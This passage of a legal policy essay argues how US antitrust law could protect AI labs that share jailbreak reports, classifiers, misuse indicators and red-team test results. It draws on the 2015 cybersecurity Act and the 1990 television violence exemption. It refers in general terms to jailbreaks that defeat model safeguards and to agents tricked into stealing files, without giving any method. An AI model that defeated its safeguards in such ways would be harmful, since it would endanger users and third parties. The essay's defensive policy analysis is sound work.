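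A numerical definition can include a very large fraud and exclude a small chemical attack. It would have a practical advantage in an antitrust exemption, because large developers already have to assess these risks and could use the same records in court.

But numerical thresholds are much easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Lab A can't tell whether its jailbreak would lead to 40 deaths or 60, and it has to decide today whether to warn Lab B. A high threshold in SB 53 spares developers paperwork about lesser dangers, but in an antitrust exemption it would leave warnings about those dangers unprotected.

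European rules cover far more harms. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident can be serious harm to one person or a violation of fundamental rights, and the accompanying code of practice adds risks such as large-scale manipulation. CSIS found that governments largely agree on what developers should do about risk, but not on which risks and harms to include. Lawmakers who base an exemption on a list of harms would have to choose those harms without such agreement.

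### What the 2015 Act lists

The 2015 Act mostly avoids that question by describing the information it covers. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify, for example, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or suspicious probing of a network. A "defensive measure" is a device, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The term excludes hacking back that substantially harms someone else's system.

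A network address used to steal passwords counts as an indicator, whether the thief works for a foreign intelligence service or wants to empty one person's bank account. The company must have a cybersecurity purpose for sharing the address, but it doesn't have to predict how much damage the thief will do.

All four parts of the example exchange have rough equivalents in the 2015 Act. A jailbreak is a method of defeating a control, a classifier is a defensive measure, a suspect account can be an indicator, and red-team results describe vulnerabilities. These equivalents support Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance's view that the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need.

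Two parts of the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat make this less certain. First, the threat must be to an information system or the information on it, but a fake invoice harms the person who pays it. Lab A could reply that the jailbreak attacks the integrity of its model. Second, the Act excludes conduct that solely violates a consumer's terms of service, which may include talking a chatbot into writing a scam letter. The Act fits better when a jailbreak makes an AI agent steal files or break into another system.

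Congress could amend the 2015 Act to treat an AI model's safeguards as security controls and to narrow the terms-of-service exclusion. The amendment would be short, but it would depend on a statute that Congress has been renewing for a few months at a time.

### The television violence exemption of 1990

Congress has also passed an antitrust exemption for an ordinary harm, television violence. In the 1980s Senator Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat, turned on his television late one night and saw someone being cut in half with a chain saw. Industry representatives told him that antitrust law prevented them from agreeing on standards for violence (Schlegel 1993, *The Television Violence Act of 1990*).

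They had some reason to worry. In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), a federal court had held part of the industry's code illegal per se. But that part restricted advertising more than one product in a short commercial and did not concern violence. The government argued that the restriction raised the price of airtime.

The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 gave the industry three years to discuss and agree on voluntary guidelines to "alleviate the negative impact of violence in telecast materials". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request* (1994) quotes this wording and notes that the Act did not protect boycotts. The Act therefore covered one harm, television violence, and one activity, developing voluntary guidelines. Companies could not act together to punish a producer for ignoring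 the guidelines.

The Senate's 1989 version had a longer list because of an amendment by Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, to cover scenes that glorified drug use and sexually explicit material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First Off* (1989). The House voted 399 to 18 for a bill that covered only violence, and the final Act also covered only violence. It is unclear why the negotiators dropped the additions. Two possible reasons are that Simon had campaigned about violence and that each addition would have given the two chambers more to disagree about.

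The exemption produced little at first. Under pressure from Simon, ABC, CBS and NBC announced joint standards in December 1992, two years into the three-year exemption. The standards restricted "gratuitous" and "excessive" violence. Schlegel objected that nobody had defined those words, or even "violence", and that the networks would interpret the standards themselves.

In June 1993 four networks agreed to broadcast warnings to parents before violent programs, partly to avoid a rating system (Los Angeles Times, *4 Networks Agree to TV Violence Warnings*, 1993). The association of independent stations adopted guidelines the same month. It reported that all its members and 53 other stations had adopted them or had similar policies. But the industry as a whole had reached no agreement when the exemption ended (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Networks endorse 'violence monitor,'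 apparently dodging federal regulation*). Ratings came only after Congress threatened to impose them in a law it passed in 1996 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Television industry agrees to rate programs for violent content*, 1996).

An exemption can remove a legal excuse for not cooperating without giving companies a reason to cooperate. Violent programs attracted viewers, so no television network wanted to give them up alone. AI labs have a stronger reason to exchange jailbreak reports, since each can fix its own model without losing much business.

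The independent stations also asked the Justice Department whether they could continue after the exemption expired on 1 December 1993. About ten weeks after the request, the department replied that it did not intend to challenge them. Taking part was voluntary, each station still chose its own programs, and nobody planned a boycott. These stations may not have legally needed the exemption, though they could not be sure of that beforehand.

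In 1999 the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a broader exemption that would have let entertainment companies develop and enforce content guidelines, but it never became law. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2001) hearing record, FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky preferred advisory opinions on specific programs, because they avoid "an exemption that covers too much". He saw little antitrust risk in publicly naming companies that broke an industry's rules, but more in an industry-wide boycott of them.

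### A model information list for AI

A new exemption could combine the 2015 Act's method with the television Act's limit on boycotts. In outline, it would protect companies that exchange the following material in good faith to reduce harm from AI:

1. Jailbreak information, meaning a method of defeating a model's safeguards and the examples, affected models, severity and repairs that a recipient needs to deal with it.
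2. Classifier material, meaning policies, training data and software for recognizing harmful requests or answers.
3. Misuse information, meaning detection methods, and the identifiers and reasons for suspicion that a recipient needs to find a suspect account.
4. Test material, meaning test sets, transcripts, grades and success rates from tests of a model's safeguards or harmful behavior.

The exemption would not protect:

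- exchanges of prices, costs, sales figures, release dates, product plans or other customer information, except for a date or product detail without which the recipient could not deal with a danger;
- agreements on prices, output or which customers to serve;
- agreements to refuse the same requests, use the same settings or ban the same people.

Existing antitrust law would determine whether anything in the second list was illegal. A court would judge each item separately, so sharing an unprotected launch date would not remove protection from a jailbreak report.

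Applied to the example exchange and to two possible agreements, the list gives these results:

| Conduct | 2026 bill | Model information list |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the jailbreak report | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| Sending the classifier with 12 scores | Doubtful | Exempt |
| Sending the 60 suspect accounts | Probably exempt for four, probably not for 56 | Exempt if Lab A sends only identifiers and its reasons for suspicion |
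| Sending the 200 test conversations | Probably exempt for 20, probably not for 180 | Exempt |
| Agreeing to stop writing invoices for new customers | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Agreeing to refuse the same pathogen questions | Probably exempt with advance notice | Not exempt |

Reducing any harm from AI would be a proper purpose, so Lab A would no longer have to show that it was thinking only of weapons. The statement in its message that the fix "should help with scams as well" would become evidence in its favor.

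A judge could often decide whether a file is a jailbreak report by reading it. Good faith would still be a question of fact, but Congress could tell courts to presume it for listed material unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. Courts would then be more likely to dismiss weak lawsuits early.

The last row of the table shows why an information list should not fully replace the bill's list of harms. An agreement to refuse certain questions takes a choice away from customers, so there is good reason to protect it only when the danger is grave. Congress could keep the six covered risks for agreements to delay or limit AI, and use the information list for exchanges that leave each lab free to decide for itself.

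### Overbreadth and disputes over content

The main weakness of the model list is the word "harmful". Two labs could build a classifier that blocks questions about how to move a company's data to one of the labs' smaller rivals, and call such questions harmful because the transfer might leak data. The labs would fail the good faith requirement if a plaintiff could prove their real reason, but proving it might take a long lawsuit. Congress could reduce the risk by excluding classifiers designed to detect mentions of competitors or attempts to switch products.

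Labs that sent each other their refusal policies every week could also coordinate without an explicit agreement. At the 2000 hearing, Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, worried that entertainment companies given immunity to agree on marketing limits could use it to coordinate their marketing in other ways. The Senate Judiciary Committee record also includes his view that anyone who wants an antitrust exemption bears the burden of persuasion. That burden is fairly easy to meet for technical reports, but harder for policies on lawful content that many customers want.

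Those policies would also cause political trouble. Senator Rand Paul is already holding up a long renewal of the 2015 Act over government pressure on social media companies. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft Great American AI Act would order a study of how the government pressures AI companies over what their models produce. Opponents could describe an exemption for classifiers of "harmful" content as permission for the largest AI companies to decide together what people may ask.

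Congress could answer this by protecting classifier material only if it concerns criminal conduct. Most of Lab A's ten ordinary categories would still qualify at least in part, including fraud, stalking, child sexual abuse material and illegal drugs. Defamation usually wouldn't, nor would much harassment. Self-harm would mostly be excluded too, which would be a serious loss, so Congress should add it by name. This limit would make the list narrower and somewhat harder to apply, but probably easier to pass. Jailbreak information wouldn't need the limit, because a general method of defeating safeguards isn't specific to any subject.

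### Keeping a list current

Lists of information are likely to become outdated sooner than lists of harms. Nerve agents will still be dangerous in 20 years, but labs may no longer use separate classifiers. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law similar to SB 53, had a special rule for distilled models, which legislators later removed. Developers might have found other ways to make small, powerful models, and the rule would have missed them. Lists of harms can also be incomplete. CSIS reports that SB 53 was the first of the state measures it compared to include loss of control over AI.

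The 2015 Act covers new techniques partly through a general phrase, "any other attribute" of a cybersecurity threat, which applies if no other law forbids disclosing that attribute. A similar phrase in an AI statute could protect technical information needed to understand a new way around a model's safeguards. Companies would have less certainty than with a named category, but more than with no category at all.

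An agency could also update the list. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would recommend changes to key definitions every year from 2028. European officials can themselves place a model under the strictest rules even if it falls below the usual computing threshold. An abandoned provision of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose covering smaller developers, but only the legislature could have approved that change.

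For an antitrust exemption, it seems reasonable to let an agency add technical material to the lists directly, because waiting for Congress could leave labs unprotected during an attack. The Justice Department should decide, with advice from the Center, since the department knows more about competition and the Center more about AI. The department should hold a short public comment period and should not be able to add any type of agreement. If it removes a category, the change should apply only to later exchanges, so that a lab can rely on the list in force on the day it sends a warning.

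Neither the June amendment nor the July bill has an expiry date. An expiry date would make Congress check whether labs had used the exemption and whether customers had suffered. But the television exemption shows that three years can be too short for companies to organize themselves, and the 2015 Act shows that Congress may not renew even a popular law on time. Seven years would be a reasonable compromise.

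An expiry clause should also cover material that labs have already exchanged. If Lab B received a classifier in the sixth year, it should be able to keep running the classifier in the eighth without losing the exemption for the original exchange.
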